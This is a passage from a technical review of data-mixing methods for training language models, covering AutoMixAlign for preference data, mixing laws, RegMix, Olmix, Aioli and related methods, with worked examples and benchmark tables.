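$$\min_\theta \max_i \; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_i|} \sum_{z \in \mathcal{D}_i} e_i(\theta; z)$$

The clipping applies to each pair separately. Corrado and colleagues would have preferred to clip the average for the whole source, but that gives biased gradient estimates when batches are small. If the generalist's loss is 0.2 higher than the specialist's on one pair and 0.2 lower on another, the unclipped excess losses average to 0, while the clipped ones average to 0.1. A source can therefore keep receiving weight when the generalist already matches the specialist overall.

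At the start of training, a source's excess loss is roughly 0.69 minus its specialist's average loss, so the first updates favour the source that its specialist learned best. This is odd for a method that its developers describe as prioritising harder tasks, but it makes sense if weight should go where there is most to learn.

The stored losses are also imperfect estimates of the attainable loss, because the specialist trained on the same pairs for up to three passes. A specialist that has memorised mislabelled pairs will have a low loss on them. Label noise then looks like room for improvement, and training pushes the generalist to memorise the same errors. Corrado and colleagues save a checkpoint every half pass and use the earliest one whose held-out accuracy is statistically close to the best, which should limit this problem.

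### Two ways to apply the weights

AutoMixAlign comes in two versions, which differ in the way the weights act on training. AMA-R multiplies the loss. It draws pairs from all $k$ sources with equal probability, computes the average clipped excess loss $\bar e_i$ of each source in the batch, and updates an internal set of weights $q$ in the manner of group DRO:

$$q_i \leftarrow \frac{q_i\, e^{\eta \bar e_i}}{\sum_j q_j\, e^{\eta \bar e_j}}, \qquad w_i = (1-c)\,q_i + \frac{c}{k}$$

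Each source weight $w_i$ includes a small equal share so that no source's weight falls to zero. The experiments use $\eta = 1$ and $c = 0.1$, so with two sources neither weight can fall below 5 per cent.

AMA-S instead changes the sampling, drawing pairs from each source with probability $w_i$ and weighting every drawn pair equally. Its weight update follows EXP3, an algorithm for repeatedly choosing among options when one sees only the results of the chosen options. The exponent becomes $\eta \bar e_i / q_i$. Dividing by $q_i$ corrects for observing the loss less often on rarely drawn sources.

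If two sources have equal weights and average clipped excess losses of 0.30 and 0.10, and the step size $\eta$ is 1, AMA-R multiplies the first source's weight by $e^{0.30} = 1.35$ and the second's by $e^{0.10} = 1.11$. Rescaling the weights to sum to one gives 55.0 and 45.0 per cent, and mixing in the equal share gives 54.5 and 45.5. AMA-S also divides each exponent by the source's weight of one half, which doubles the exponents to 0.60 and 0.20. The same rescaling and mixing then give 58.9 and 41.1 per cent.

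| Source weights | AMA-R | AMA-S |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0 / 50.0 | 50.0 / 50.0 |
| After one update | 54.5 / 45.5 | 58.9 / 41.1 |
| After 20 updates, if the excess losses stay at 0.30 and 0.10 | 93.4 / 6.6 | 72.5 / 27.5 |

The last row shows that the two versions behave differently if the gap persists. AMA-R multiplies the ratio of the two internal weights by 1.22 at every step, so the weaker source ends up with almost all the weight. AMA-S instead settles at 75 and 25 per cent, in proportion to the excess losses. A batch of 256 pairs nearly always includes some from both sources, and the internal weights stop moving once $\bar e_i/q_i$ is the same for both. In real training the excess losses respond to the weights, so neither version will necessarily go this far.

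Corrado and colleagues also constructed a case in which multiplying the loss works badly. They combined 10,000 safety pairs with ten copies of a 250-pair coding set and treated each copy as a separate source. AMA-R samples all eleven sources equally, so in one pass it trained on only about 1,136 safety pairs, and the share of non-toxic answers peaked at 90 per cent. AMA-S sampled safety pairs more often, and the share quickly rose to nearly 100 per cent. No developer would split data this way, but the test shows that AMA-R cannot compensate for pairs that it never samples.

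### What the convergence theorem promises

Corrado and colleagues prove a convergence result for AMA-S. After $T$ training steps, the loss on the worst source, averaged over those steps, is within about $1/\sqrt{T}$ of the lowest that any model in the family could reach. A similar result from Sagawa and colleagues applies to AMA-R. Both results assume that the loss is convex, which means training can't get stuck in a local minimum worse than the global one. This assumption holds for linear regression but not for language models.

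The proof for AMA-S also differs from the experiments. It uses the ordinary loss, bounded by 1, instead of the clipped excess loss. It mixes in a much larger equal share ($c = 0.5$) and uses a step size of $1/4k$, which is 0.083 for three sources, instead of 1. Its guarantee covers the average over training, not the final model. Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem only guarantees that the algorithm solves the worst-source problem. A model that solves it may still score lower on benchmarks than one trained with well-chosen fixed weights.

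### Results on Zephyr 7B

The experiments all start from Zephyr 7B, an open model already trained with supervised fine-tuning, and combine preference datasets for chat, code and safety. The chat data are votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, except in the test that combines only chat and safety, which uses UltraFeedback. The code pairs come from CodeUltraFeedback and the safety pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. The table gives average benchmark scores. "Averaged specialists" is a model made by taking the unweighted average of the specialists' parameters.

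| Sources | Starting model | Size-proportional | Equal-share | Averaged specialists | AMA-R | AMA-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat and code | 36.08 | 35.14 | 35.47 | 39.43 | 41.75 | 40.19 |
| Chat and safety | 31.85 | 49.37 | 53.21 | 50.51 | 53.50 | 53.81 |
| Chat, code and safety | 39.18 | 50.95 | 44.96 | 51.50 | 54.38 | 53.18 |

Both versions of AutoMixAlign beat both fixed rules in every row, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on which rule is used for comparison. Corrado and colleagues report an improvement of up to 9.42 per cent over standard DPO with uniform mixing. This figure is the difference in percentage points between AMA-R (54.38) and equal-share mixing (44.96) with all three sources. Size-proportional mixing scored 50.95 on the same data, so AMA-R beat the better fixed rule by 3.43 points.

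The largest gain over the better fixed rule is AMA-R's 6.28 points on chat and code. But in that setup, both fixed rules left the model worse than before preference training, mainly because they damaged its coding. Under size-proportional mixing, the score on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, fell from 49.90 to 37.77. Training under the same rule on those two sources plus safety pairs gave a score of 50.00. It is hard to see why safety pairs would help coding, so the low two-source score may be partly bad luck. Corrado and colleagues evaluated only one model per method and setup, so their results don't show how much scores vary between runs.

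On chat and safety, the choice between fixed rules affected the average score far more than using AutoMixAlign did. Moving from size-proportional to equal-share mixing raised the average by 3.84 points, and AMA-S added only another 0.60. Almost all of the first gain came from IFEval and the chat test AlpacaEval, where the score rose from 6.90 to 15.51. Non-toxicity was at least 99.7 per cent under all four methods.

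A high average can also hide a lower safety score. With all three sources, AMA-R had the best average, but 95.91 per cent of its answers to the toxicity test were non-toxic, compared with 99.91 per cent for size-proportional mixing. A team that puts safety first might prefer size-proportional mixing despite its lower average, or AMA-S, which scored 99.80 per cent on the toxicity test.

None of the baselines was a hand-tuned mix, so these results don't show whether AutoMixAlign would beat one, but they allow a rough comparison at equal compute. Training all the specialists takes about as many updates as one ordinary DPO run over the pooled data, and so does training the generalist. The total stays at about two runs as sources are added, provided the total number of pairs stays the same, and the specialists can train in parallel. With two runs, a developer could instead try both fixed rules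 and keep the better model, which would score 35.47, 53.21 and 50.95 in the three setups. AMA-R beats those scores by 6.28, 0.29 and 3.43 points. A team with enough compute for twenty runs, like the one behind Olmo 3, could try many more mixes.

### Separating the weights from the clipping

Besides choosing source weights, AutoMixAlign changes the training loss by clipping it. Once the generalist matches the specialist on a pair, the clipped loss and its gradient are zero for that pair, whereas ordinary DPO would keep increasing the margin. Clipping therefore stops training early on each pair, which would help prevent overfitting regardless of the source weights.

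Corrado and colleagues ran variants on chat, code and safety that separate the effect of clipping the loss from the effect of learning the weights. One variant keeps the clipped loss but fixes the weights at equal shares. Another keeps the learned weights but trains the model on the unclipped excess loss. The stored specialist loss is a constant, so subtracting it leaves the ordinary DPO gradient unchanged.

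| Chat, code and safety | AMA-R | AMA-S |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, ordinary DPO loss | 44.96 | 44.96 |
| Learned weights only | 52.61 | 51.42 |
| Clipping only, equal shares | 52.61 | 52.05 |
| Learned weights and clipping | 54.38 | 53.18 |

Clipping and learned weights each close most of the gap to equal-share mixing on their own. Their effects overlap, presumably because both keep the model from overtraining on a source it has already learned. In AMA-S without clipping, the generalist overtook the specialist on the coding pairs within half a pass, before the first saved checkpoint, and its MBPP score ended slightly below the starting model's.

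The row for learned weights only isolates the effect of source weights because it keeps the ordinary loss. With that loss, size-proportional mixing, the better fixed rule, scored 50.95, and learned weights scored 1.66 points higher in AMA-R and 0.47 higher in AMA-S. With clipping, moving from equal to learned weights adds 1.77 points in AMA-R and 1.13 in AMA-S.

These differences are small enough for run-to-run noise to matter, and the table provides a rough measure of that noise. With the weights fixed at equal shares, AMA-R and AMA-S are almost the same algorithm, because both sample the sources equally and give them equal weight. Their averages still differ by 0.56 points, and their AlpacaEval scores are 9.69 and 13.90. The learned weights probably help a little, since the difference is positive in all four comparisons, but one model per variant isn't enough to be sure.

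Another variant fixes the weights at the average of those learned during a run, as DoReMi does, and keeps the clipping. For AMA-R, this scored 54.09, practically the same as adapting the weights throughout. For AMA-S, it scored 50.70, lower than clipping with equal shares. Corrado and colleagues conclude that adaptive weights are critical. The AMA-R result suggests otherwise, because a good fixed mix did nearly as well, and people can also find a fixed mix by trial.

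Clipping might also have a smaller advantage over a hand-tuned baseline. Teams that tune by hand usually tune the number of pairs and the learning rate too, and both settings also limit overtraining. But they apply to the whole run, while clipping can stop training on an easy source and continue on a hard one.

### Groups of people instead of datasets

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies group DRO to DPO directly, without specialists, by minimising the raw DPO loss of the worst group. (The method shares its abbreviation, GRPO, with an unrelated reinforcement learning method.) These are mainly groups of people that disagree with each other. The prompt states which group the model is answering for, so the model can learn a different preference for each.

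Ramesh and colleagues used synthetic tests to separate two reasons why a group might do badly. When the groups differed only in size, weighting each pair by the inverse of its group's size, which amounts to equal-share mixing, came fairly close to the robust method. When the groups were the same size but one was harder to learn, equal shares changed nothing and the robust method did clearly better. In a test with real data, they trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to predict how people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan answer survey questions. They used a variant of DPO with a squared loss and averaged the results over five runs. The robust version moved weight to the two groups that started out worst, and improved both the loss and the accuracy of the worst group.

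Weighting by raw loss is easier to justify here than across chat, code and safety, because all the groups answer the same kind of question in the same format. It could still be misleading if the answers from one country were harder to predict. Ramesh and colleagues also suggest the method for topics such as mathematics and physics, but their experiments don't cover them. They report that it offers no significant advantage when the groups are balanced and similarly difficult, and that protecting the worst group may lower average performance.

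Some robust methods for preference data work without considering sources. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) guards against labelling errors in individual pairs by training against the least favourable preference probability within a set range of the estimated one. This could make a noisy source less harmful, but the developer still has to choose the source weights.

### Weighting finished models

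One can also postpone the weighting until after training. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, short for Mixing Preference Optimization, train a separate model for each preference, for instance with DPO, and then combine the models' probabilities:

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x,\lambda)} \prod_{k} \pi_k(y \mid x)^{\lambda_k}$$

The weights $\lambda_k$ add up to 1, and $Z$ rescales the result into probabilities. The algorithm picks the weights that minimise the average of $\log Z$ over prompts, which it estimates by sampling answers from the starting model. Setting the derivatives equal shows that, at the minimum, the combined model is equally far from every specialist with a positive weight, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A specialist gets zero weight if the combination of the others is at least as close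 to it.

That happened in a test with models for helpful, harmless and humorous answers, all built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. With a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model, the weight on the humorous model went to about zero, because the harmless model already scored well enough on humour. The table shows how often a judge model preferred each combination to the starting model. Reward Soups is an earlier method that averages the specialised models with equal weights.

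| | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak penalty, equal weights (Reward Soups) | 44.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 | 44.8 | 53.5 |
| Weak penalty, learned weights (MPO) | 46.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 46.3 | 51.2 |
| Strong penalty, equal weights (Reward Soups) | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.9 |
| Strong penalty, learned weights (MPO) | 54.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 | 53.1 | 55.0 |

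The learned weights raise the lowest score in both cases, which is the method's goal. With the weak penalty, they lower the average by more than two points, so equal weights would be better for anyone who cares about the average. The two methods also combine the models differently, which may explain part of the difference in their results.

In a smaller test, on writing film reviews that are both positive and short, Wang and colleagues compared the learned weight with six weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The algorithm chose 0.386 for the positivity model and did better on its own objective than any of the six. But the nearest grid point was 0.4, so a manual search would have found almost the same weight. Hand tuning takes little compute here because the models already exist and trying another weight needs no new training.

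For chat and code, Corrado and colleagues also merged their specialists by averaging parameters in proportions of 75 to 25. The merged model scored 40.43, slightly above AMA-S at 40.19, without any training of a generalist. In their other two setups, no merged model came close to AutoMixAlign.

### Loss-guided mixing in 2026

Recent methods outside preference training differ on whether to raise or lower the weight of high-loss sources. *Beyond Data Schedule* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents LARE, a pretraining method that lowers it. LARE makes each source's loss multiplier inversely proportional to the square root of its current loss and doesn't change the sampling. The argument is that higher-loss sources also produce noisier gradients, and a smaller multiplier evens out the noise.

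In Li and colleagues' main comparison, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on seven parts general knowledge text to one part mathematics. The mathematical text had the lower loss, and LARE gave it a multiplier about 2.3 times that of the general text. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 27.67 to 39.80, and the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, rose from 31.40 to 32.24. Group DRO on the same raw losses would have shifted weight toward the general text instead. A hand-set multiplier of 2 for mathematics, one of five tried, gave 38.59 on GSM8K and 32.27 on MMLU, so a short manual sweep produced nearly the same result as LARE but needed several runs instead of one.

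*TANDEM* (2026) gives a reason to expect learned weights to help more in supervised fine-tuning than in pretraining. It proves that equal weights are already a valid solution when the training and validation losses on each source agree, which is roughly the case when data are plentiful and the model sees them only once. When data are scarce or repeated, the two losses diverge and the weights start to matter. Preference training often repeats its smaller sources, so the argument plausibly applies there too. But it also implies that an algorithm should track validation loss, whereas AutoMixAlign sets its weights from training loss.

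Zhang (2026), in *DomainPilot*, is unusual in comparing a loss-guided mix with a manually tuned one, also in supervised fine-tuning. The method records the loss on each domain during a run and fits a curve to it:

$$L_i(D) = a_i D^{-\alpha_i} + b_i$$

Here $D$ is the number of training steps, $b_i$ is the level at which the loss should flatten out, and $\alpha_i$ is how fast it gets there. A domain receives more data if it has a high $b_i$, a low $\alpha_i$ or a current loss well above $b_i$. The new mix stays fixed for the next run. On Qwen3-1.7B, the procedure raised the share of agent data by 25 per cent and software engineering data by 15 per cent, relative to their earlier shares, and cut chat by 8 per cent.

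The new mix beat the manual one on all four benchmarks. Scores rose from 23.2 to 27.0 on LiveCodeBench, from 54.5 to 58.1 on a test of tool use (BFCL), from 69.8 to 71.8 on a general knowledge test, and by 1.8 points on competition mathematics. Zhang attributes the gains to the loss curves, but the fits give little support for that. They explain between 18 and 64 per cent of the variation in the loss. For four of the five domains with published fits, the amplitude $a_i$ is below one ten-billionth, which makes the fitted curve a flat line. The speed $\alpha_i$ then has no visible effect on the curve, so the data can't have determined it, yet it is one of the three factors that set the new shares. Favouring a high $b_i$ is also questionable, because it sends more data to domains whose loss has a high floor, and excess loss subtracts that floor. Someone who suspected that the model needed more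 agent and software data could have made the same changes. *DomainPilot* also outlines a second stage that would measure how the domains affect one another by varying their shares in trial runs, but Zhang has not yet tested it.

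## Predicting the best mixture from trial runs

Hand tuning can only pick the best of the mixes that people try. A formula fitted to the same trial runs can also suggest how untried weights would do. Researchers developed this approach for pretraining, and most of the evidence still comes from there. *Olmix* divides it into three steps:

1. Train small models on many different mixes and evaluate each one. These are the proxy runs.
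2. Fit a mixing law to the results, that is, a formula that predicts performance from the source weights.
3. Find the mix with the best predicted performance and train the full-size model on it.

The weights then stay fixed throughout the final run, as they do in DoReMi.

### The log-linear law

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, looked for a simple formula for the second step. They trained models with 70 and 160 million parameters on five mixes of GitHub code and web pages, with code making up between 25 and 75 per cent. When they subtracted a suitable constant from the loss on either source, the logarithm of the remainder fell in a straight line as that source's share rose. For any number of sources $M$, this becomes

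$$L_i(r) = c_i + k_i \exp\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{M} t_{ij}\, r_j\Big)$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss on held-out text from domain $i$, and $r_j$ is the share of source $j$ in the training mix. The constant $c_i$ is the loss that no change of mix can remove, and $k_i$ sets the scale of the rest. The coefficient $t_{ij}$ measures how training on source $j$ affects the loss on domain $i$, and a negative value means that the source lowers the loss. The values of $c_i$, $k_i$ and $t_{ij}$ come from fitting the formula to the proxy runs.

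To test the formula, Ye and colleagues added books as a third source, fitted the law to 24 mixes and predicted the losses on 8 others. The average error on GitHub code was 0.037, compared with 0.876 for always guessing the middle of the range. In a separate fit with five domains, most had little effect on each other, but dialogue helped with internet text, and symbolic data such as code hurt prose.

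Suppose a fit to code and web text gives these two laws (the numbers are invented):

$$L_{\text{code}} = 0.8 + 1.5\,e^{-2.0\,r_{\text{code}} - 0.5\,r_{\text{web}}}, \qquad L_{\text{web}} = 2.4 + 0.9\,e^{-0.2\,r_{\text{code}} - 1.4\,r_{\text{web}}}$$

Each source mainly lowers its own loss and helps a little with the other.

| Code share | Predicted code loss | Predicted web loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
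| 25% | 1.43 | 2.70 | 2.06 |
| 50% | 1.23 | 2.80 | 2.02 |
| 60% | 1.17 | 2.86 | 2.01 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 2.95 | 2.02 |

The average is lowest at 60.5 per cent code, but any share from 50 to 75 per cent comes within 0.01 of that minimum. The best share also depends heavily on how much weight the developer gives code loss relative to web loss, which the law can't determine. If code loss counts twice as much, the best share rises to 86 per cent.

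Fitting the formula takes at least $M+1$ proxy runs, because it has $M+1$ unknown numbers for each domain, not counting $k_i$. The shares add up to 1, so adding the same number to every $t_{ij}$ multiplies the exponential by a constant, which makes $k_i$ redundant.

Ye and colleagues then used separate scaling laws for training length and model size to extrapolate from small runs to a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. The resulting mix performed about as well as the dataset's default mix would with 48 per cent more training steps.

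### Decision trees instead of a formula

*RegMix* (2024) uses LightGBM to fit decision trees instead of a curve. Each tree divides the possible mixes into regions by thresholds on the source weights, and the prediction is the sum of many trees' outputs. This avoids assuming a particular shape for the relationship but needs more runs (RegMix used 512 for 17 sources). The fitted trees can predict the results of a million mixes in under ten seconds of processor time. RegMix averages the 100 mixes with the best predictions so that the final choice depends less on any single error. The method requires the small and large models to rank the mixes in the same order, but their losses can differ.

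In Yuan and colleagues' pretraining comparison, RegMix averaged 48.22 on the 13 benchmarks, about 2.5 points above the manual weights and 0.3 below their own Bayesian method. But it gave 87 per cent of the weight to the web pages that had accounted for nearly all of DoReMi's gain. A person could have found that source by training on each source separately.

### How many runs, and how small

These methods differ in their formulas, proxy sizes and numbers of runs, and these choices often go unexplained. *Olmix* tested the choices one at a time on 24 topics of web text, using 1-billion-parameter target models. It measured performance as the average bits per byte over 52 tasks, which is lower when a model gives the correct answers a higher probability.

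Proxies with 15 million parameters or more ranked the mixes much as the target models did, with a rank correlation above 0.89. With 1-million-parameter proxies, the correlation dropped to 0.73. RegMix recommends 1-million-parameter models, but its "1M" model really has closer to 15 million parameters, according to the Olmix team's check of RegMix's public code.

To find out how many runs the log-linear law needs, the team varied the number of domains $m$ from 6 to 24 and trained between $m+1$ and $5(m+1)$ proxies. The error fell in the same way for every $m$ and was close to zero from $3(m+1)$ runs onwards. Earlier work had assumed that the number of runs must grow with $m^2$, because each pair of domains might interact.

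The best formula depended on the number of runs. A power law called BiMix fitted best with 25 runs and the log-linear law with 75 or more, while RegMix's trees needed more than 118 to fit well. This probably explains why several papers each found their own formula to be the best. Fitting a separate law for each task and averaging the predictions also helped, giving 0.765 bits per byte compared with 0.774 for a single law fitted to the average.

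*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) derives another law from a theoretical model of learning. The law's mixtures gave lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error) than those from the log-linear law, RegMix or BiMix in every pretraining setting tested.

### Repetition caps and penalties

A fitted law may recommend far more of a source than exists. If code is 5 per cent of the available text and the law asks for 40 per cent, a run as long as the whole dataset would repeat the code eight times. Olmix therefore adds a cap:

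$$p_j \le \frac{k N_j}{R}$$

Here $p_j$ is the weight of source $j$, $N_j$ is its size, $R$ is the total amount of training data, and $k$ is the maximum number of passes. In the three-source preference example, with 2,000 safety pairs and a training total of 20,000 pairs, a cap of two passes limits the safety weight to 20 per cent, which is the weight it has in the hand-set 50/30/20 split.

With a limit of four passes, Olmix got 0.765 bits per byte when the cap applied only to the final mix, and a worse 0.786 when it also applied to the proxy runs. Capping the proxy runs probably hurt the result because they then covered less of the range of possible mixes.

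Olmix also keeps the final mix from moving too far from a starting point. It minimises

$$\hat f(p) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

where $\hat f(p)$ is the predicted average loss, $p_0$ is the starting mix, and the KL divergence measures how far $p$ has moved from it. The mix that minimised the prediction alone didn't produce the best 1-billion-parameter model, and a penalty of $\lambda = 0.05$ improved the result. This makes sense because the law has errors, and a search for the lowest prediction tends to find mixes whose errors happen to make them look good.

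In Olmix, $p_0$ is the size-proportional mix, but it could also be a mix set by hand. In the two-source example, suppose the hand-set mix is 40 per cent code. A penalty of 0.05 then moves the optimum from 60.5 per cent code to about 56 per cent. A larger penalty would keep it closer to 40 per cent, which suits a developer who trusts the hand-set mix more than the law's prediction.

A starting mix also helps in choosing the proxy runs. When Olmix scattered them around a deliberately good mix, the resulting 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.763, about the same as when they were scattered around the size-proportional mix (0.765). Scattering them around a deliberately poor mix gave 0.797.

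### Reusing old ratios

Developers keep adding, removing and revising datasets, and each change makes the old mix outdated. Repeating all the proxy runs every time takes a lot of compute, so Olmix fixes the ratios between the unchanged sources and treats them as one source. Suppose three sources have weights of 25, 25 and 50 per cent, and developers add a fourth. Olmix then needs to find only the split between the old group and the new source. If the old group gets 40 per cent and the new source gets 60, the final weights are 10, 10, 20 and 60 per cent.

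The team simulated five successive changes, ending with 64 domains. Reusing ratios took 216 proxy runs in total and improved average bits per byte by 11.6 per cent over size-proportional mixing. Recomputing everything took 832 runs and gave a 12.2 per cent improvement, but only 10.8 per cent when limited to about as many runs as reuse. Reuse works less well when old and new sources affect the same tasks. After adding a code dataset, for instance, the team got better results by also recomputing the weight of web pages about software.

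The 11.6 per cent gain is large, but it is measured against a fixed rule. *Olmix* does not compare its mixes with a hand-tuned one, although it describes manual tuning as common practice.

### Aioli: good formulas with bad coefficients

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aioli*, examined several pretraining methods together, including some that change the weights during training. They showed that all of these methods minimise the average loss under an assumed mixing law. For the methods that fit a law to separate runs, it is the log-linear law. For methods that adjust weights during training, the law is linear and describes only the next stretch of training:

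$$L_i^{t+1} = L_i^{t} - \sum_j A_{ij}^{t}\, p_j^{t}$$

The coefficient $A_{ij}^t$ is how much training on source $j$ at stage $t$ reduces the loss on source $i$. The methods differ mainly in how they set these coefficients. DoReMi, for example, sets $A_{ij}^t$ to zero whenever $i \neq j$, which amounts to assuming that no source helps or hurts another.

Chen, Hu and colleagues checked both laws on models with 160 million parameters and six combinations of pretraining sources. Both fit well, with the log-linear law explaining 99.1 per cent of the variation in loss and the linear law 94.7 per cent. But the methods that adjust weights during training often set coefficients far from the best-fitting values, and methods with less accurate coefficients tended to perform worse.

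The table shows how much each method changed average perplexity compared with equal-share mixing. Negative numbers are improvements. Grid search trains on up to ten mixes and keeps the best. Skill-It trains one model per source to learn how the sources affect each other, and DoGE compares the sources' gradients.

| Sources | Grid search | Log-linear law | Skill-It | DoReMi | DoGE | Aioli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
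| arXiv, Stack Exchange | −0.40 | −0.24 | −0.33 | −0.31 | +0.42 | −0.21 |
| GitHub, C4 web text | −0.41 | −0.11 | +0.55 | +5.30 | +0.18 | −0.34 |
| Books, Stack Exchange | −0.65 | −0.64 | −0.73 | −0.22 | −0.68 | −0.44 |
| arXiv, books, Stack Exchange | −0.25 | −0.60 | −0.57 | −0.39 | +1.84 | −0.23 |
| Common Crawl, GitHub, Wikipedia | +0.30 | +0.24 | −0.20 | +6.90 | +0.60 | −0.20 |
| All seven sources | +0.49 | +1.64 | −0.18 | +0.70 | +0.95 | −0.24 |

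No earlier method beat equal shares every time, though Skill-It came close. The log-linear law's results fit Olmix's later rule that $m$ sources need $3(m+1)$ runs, which means 9 for two sources, 12 for three and 24 for seven. The law had a budget of ten full runs. It beat equal shares in all three two-source tests and some of the three-source tests, but did clearly worse with seven sources. Chen, Hu and colleagues also suspect that a bigger budget would have helped.

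Their own method, Aioli, estimates the coefficients during the final run. For part of each stage, it trains for short intervals on mixes dominated by one source at a time and records how each interval changes the validation loss on every source. It then shifts weight to the sources that reduce the total loss most. Aioli needs no extra runs, and it beat equal shares on all six combinations, by 0.27 points on average and about 0.5 to 1.2 per cent in each case. Grid search, the method in the table closest to tuning by hand, beat Aioli on four of the six but required trial runs. It did worse than equal shares on the other two, presumably because it didn't try equal shares, which a person tuning by hand probably would have.

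Shorter trial runs can be much less reliable. In another test, the earlier methods had only half the compute of one full run to learn their weights. With all seven sources, the log-linear law's mix had a perplexity of 37.7, compared with 26.4 for equal shares. Adjusting the learned weights with Aioli during the final run lowered the perplexity to 25.7, and it improved results for 28 of the 30 combinations of method and data.

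### Simple rules against manual and learned mixes

*Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (Held, Paranjape and colleagues, 2025) includes a manual mix in its comparison of methods on Dolma, a pretraining collection, with models of up to 4.1 billion parameters. This mix had been used for an earlier model in the Olmo series. It stays close to size-proportional mixing but doubles Wikipedia's share and halves Common Crawl's.

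They also tested UniMax, a rule that makes the shares as equal as possible without repeating any source more than a set number of times. It needs no trial runs. In the three-source preference example, with a cap of two passes, it gives 40 per cent chat, 40 per cent code and 20 per cent safety.

Their own method, UtiliMax, adds an estimate of how useful each source is for each task and balances this against a penalty for unequal shares. One version estimates usefulness from ablations, training a small model on each source alone. The other has a language model rate 256 documents from each source, which takes about a two-hundredth of the compute. The table shows the average rank of some of the 15 methods across tasks at the largest model size, with 1 the best possible. In the "scarce data" setting, the researchers shrank the sources so that many mixes had to repeat some of them.

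| Method | Plentiful data | Scarce data |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-share | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| Size-proportional | 10.4 | 5.6 |
| Manual (Olmo) | 9.5 | 5.4 |
| UniMax | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| DoReMi, best of three versions | 10.3 | 9.1 |
| Online Data Mixing, best of two versions | 5.1 | 8.5 |
| UtiliMax with ablations | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| UtiliMax with a language model's ratings | 3.4 | 2.9 |

UniMax beat the manual mix and every earlier learned method in both settings. But in the scarce-data setting, which imitates the training budget the manual mix was designed for, that mix ranked ahead of all versions of DoReMi and Online Data Mixing, a method that adjusts weights during training.

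The trial runs added little. Held and colleagues trained 17 models to estimate how useful each source was, yet UtiliMax with those estimates ranked slightly below UniMax in both settings. Averaged over all model sizes, the two were nearly tied. Methods that used the same ablations without penalising unequal shares did badly in at least one setting. The language model's ratings gave the best ranks in the table, but across all model sizes they fell behind UniMax when data were plentiful (5.3 to 4.7). It would therefore be sensible to compare a mixing law for preference data with UniMax, as well as with a hand-tuned mix, before crediting it.

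### Bayesian search

Bayesian search chooses its trial mixes one at a time, whereas the methods described so far usually choose them all in advance. It typically fits a Gaussian process, a model that gives each untried mix a predicted score and a measure of uncertainty. It then tries a mix with a high predicted score, or one whose prediction is uncertain enough that it could still score well.

Chen, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) applied this to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning in *ADMIRE-BayesOpt*. For fine-tuning, they mixed sources from the Tulu 3 collection and trained Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 200,000 examples per run. One version of the search chooses the model size for each trial as well as the mix, so it can run most trials on small models and a few on large ones. They report that this version found the best mix for the larger models over 500 per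 cent faster than RegMix. They also released 460 complete fine-tuning runs, which took more than 13,000 processor-hours, or about 28 per run, so that other researchers can test search methods without training any models.

Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixture Optimization*, built a similar resource from 472 pretraining runs. Their search, which also varies model size and training length, was 3.3 times faster than random search. *DUET* combines Bayesian search with selection of individual examples, for developers who get only coarse, noisy feedback about their target task. A team that judges candidate models partly by talking to them is in a similar position. But these speed comparisons are between automatic searches, and a faster search doesn't necessarily find a better mix than people would.

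For supervised fine-tuning, *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* compares a fitted law with a grid search over trial mixes. The law's weights performed on par with the best weights from the grid search, and the loss on each domain was on average 0.66 per cent above the lowest the search reached.

### The cost of proxies for preference data

If Olmix's rule held for preference data, five sources would need 18 runs and twenty would need 63. At the earlier rough estimate of 30 processor-hours to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 100,000 pairs, those runs would take 540 and 1,890 processor-hours and cost about $1,100 and $3,800. The Olmo 3 team trained at least twenty models to set its preference mix by hand, so for a handful of sources a mixing law would take about as many runs. Reusing old ratios would save the most runs when there are many sources.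 Adding a twentieth source to a mix of nineteen would take 9 runs instead of 63.

Pretraining proxies take little compute because they can be tiny. Researchers can use a model with 30 million parameters to find which mix lowers the loss, even if the model can't answer a question. Preference training starts from a model that already answers prompts, and such models are rarely that small. *FastMix* (2026) notes the same problem for supervised fine-tuning. For fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model, RegMix's search took 115.9 processor-hours, while FastMix's search, which adjusts the mix by gradient descent, took 2.2.

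Half a billion parameters is a more realistic size for a preference proxy. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that results from a model this size can carry over to larger ones. They trained reward models on preference pairs, learning a separate weight for each pair. The weights learned with a 0.5-billion-parameter model also improved models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, compared with no weighting. However, they weighted pairs rather than sources, and their models only scored answers.

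DPO results from small proxies may be harder to transfer to larger models. Many of Olmo 3's rejected answers came from a model with 0.6 billion parameters. A proxy of that size may already write answers much like the rejected ones, so training on the same pair could affect it differently than a 7-billion-parameter model. The survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) cautions more generally that neither fitted laws nor other shortcuts guarantee results beyond the model sizes and data they were tested on.

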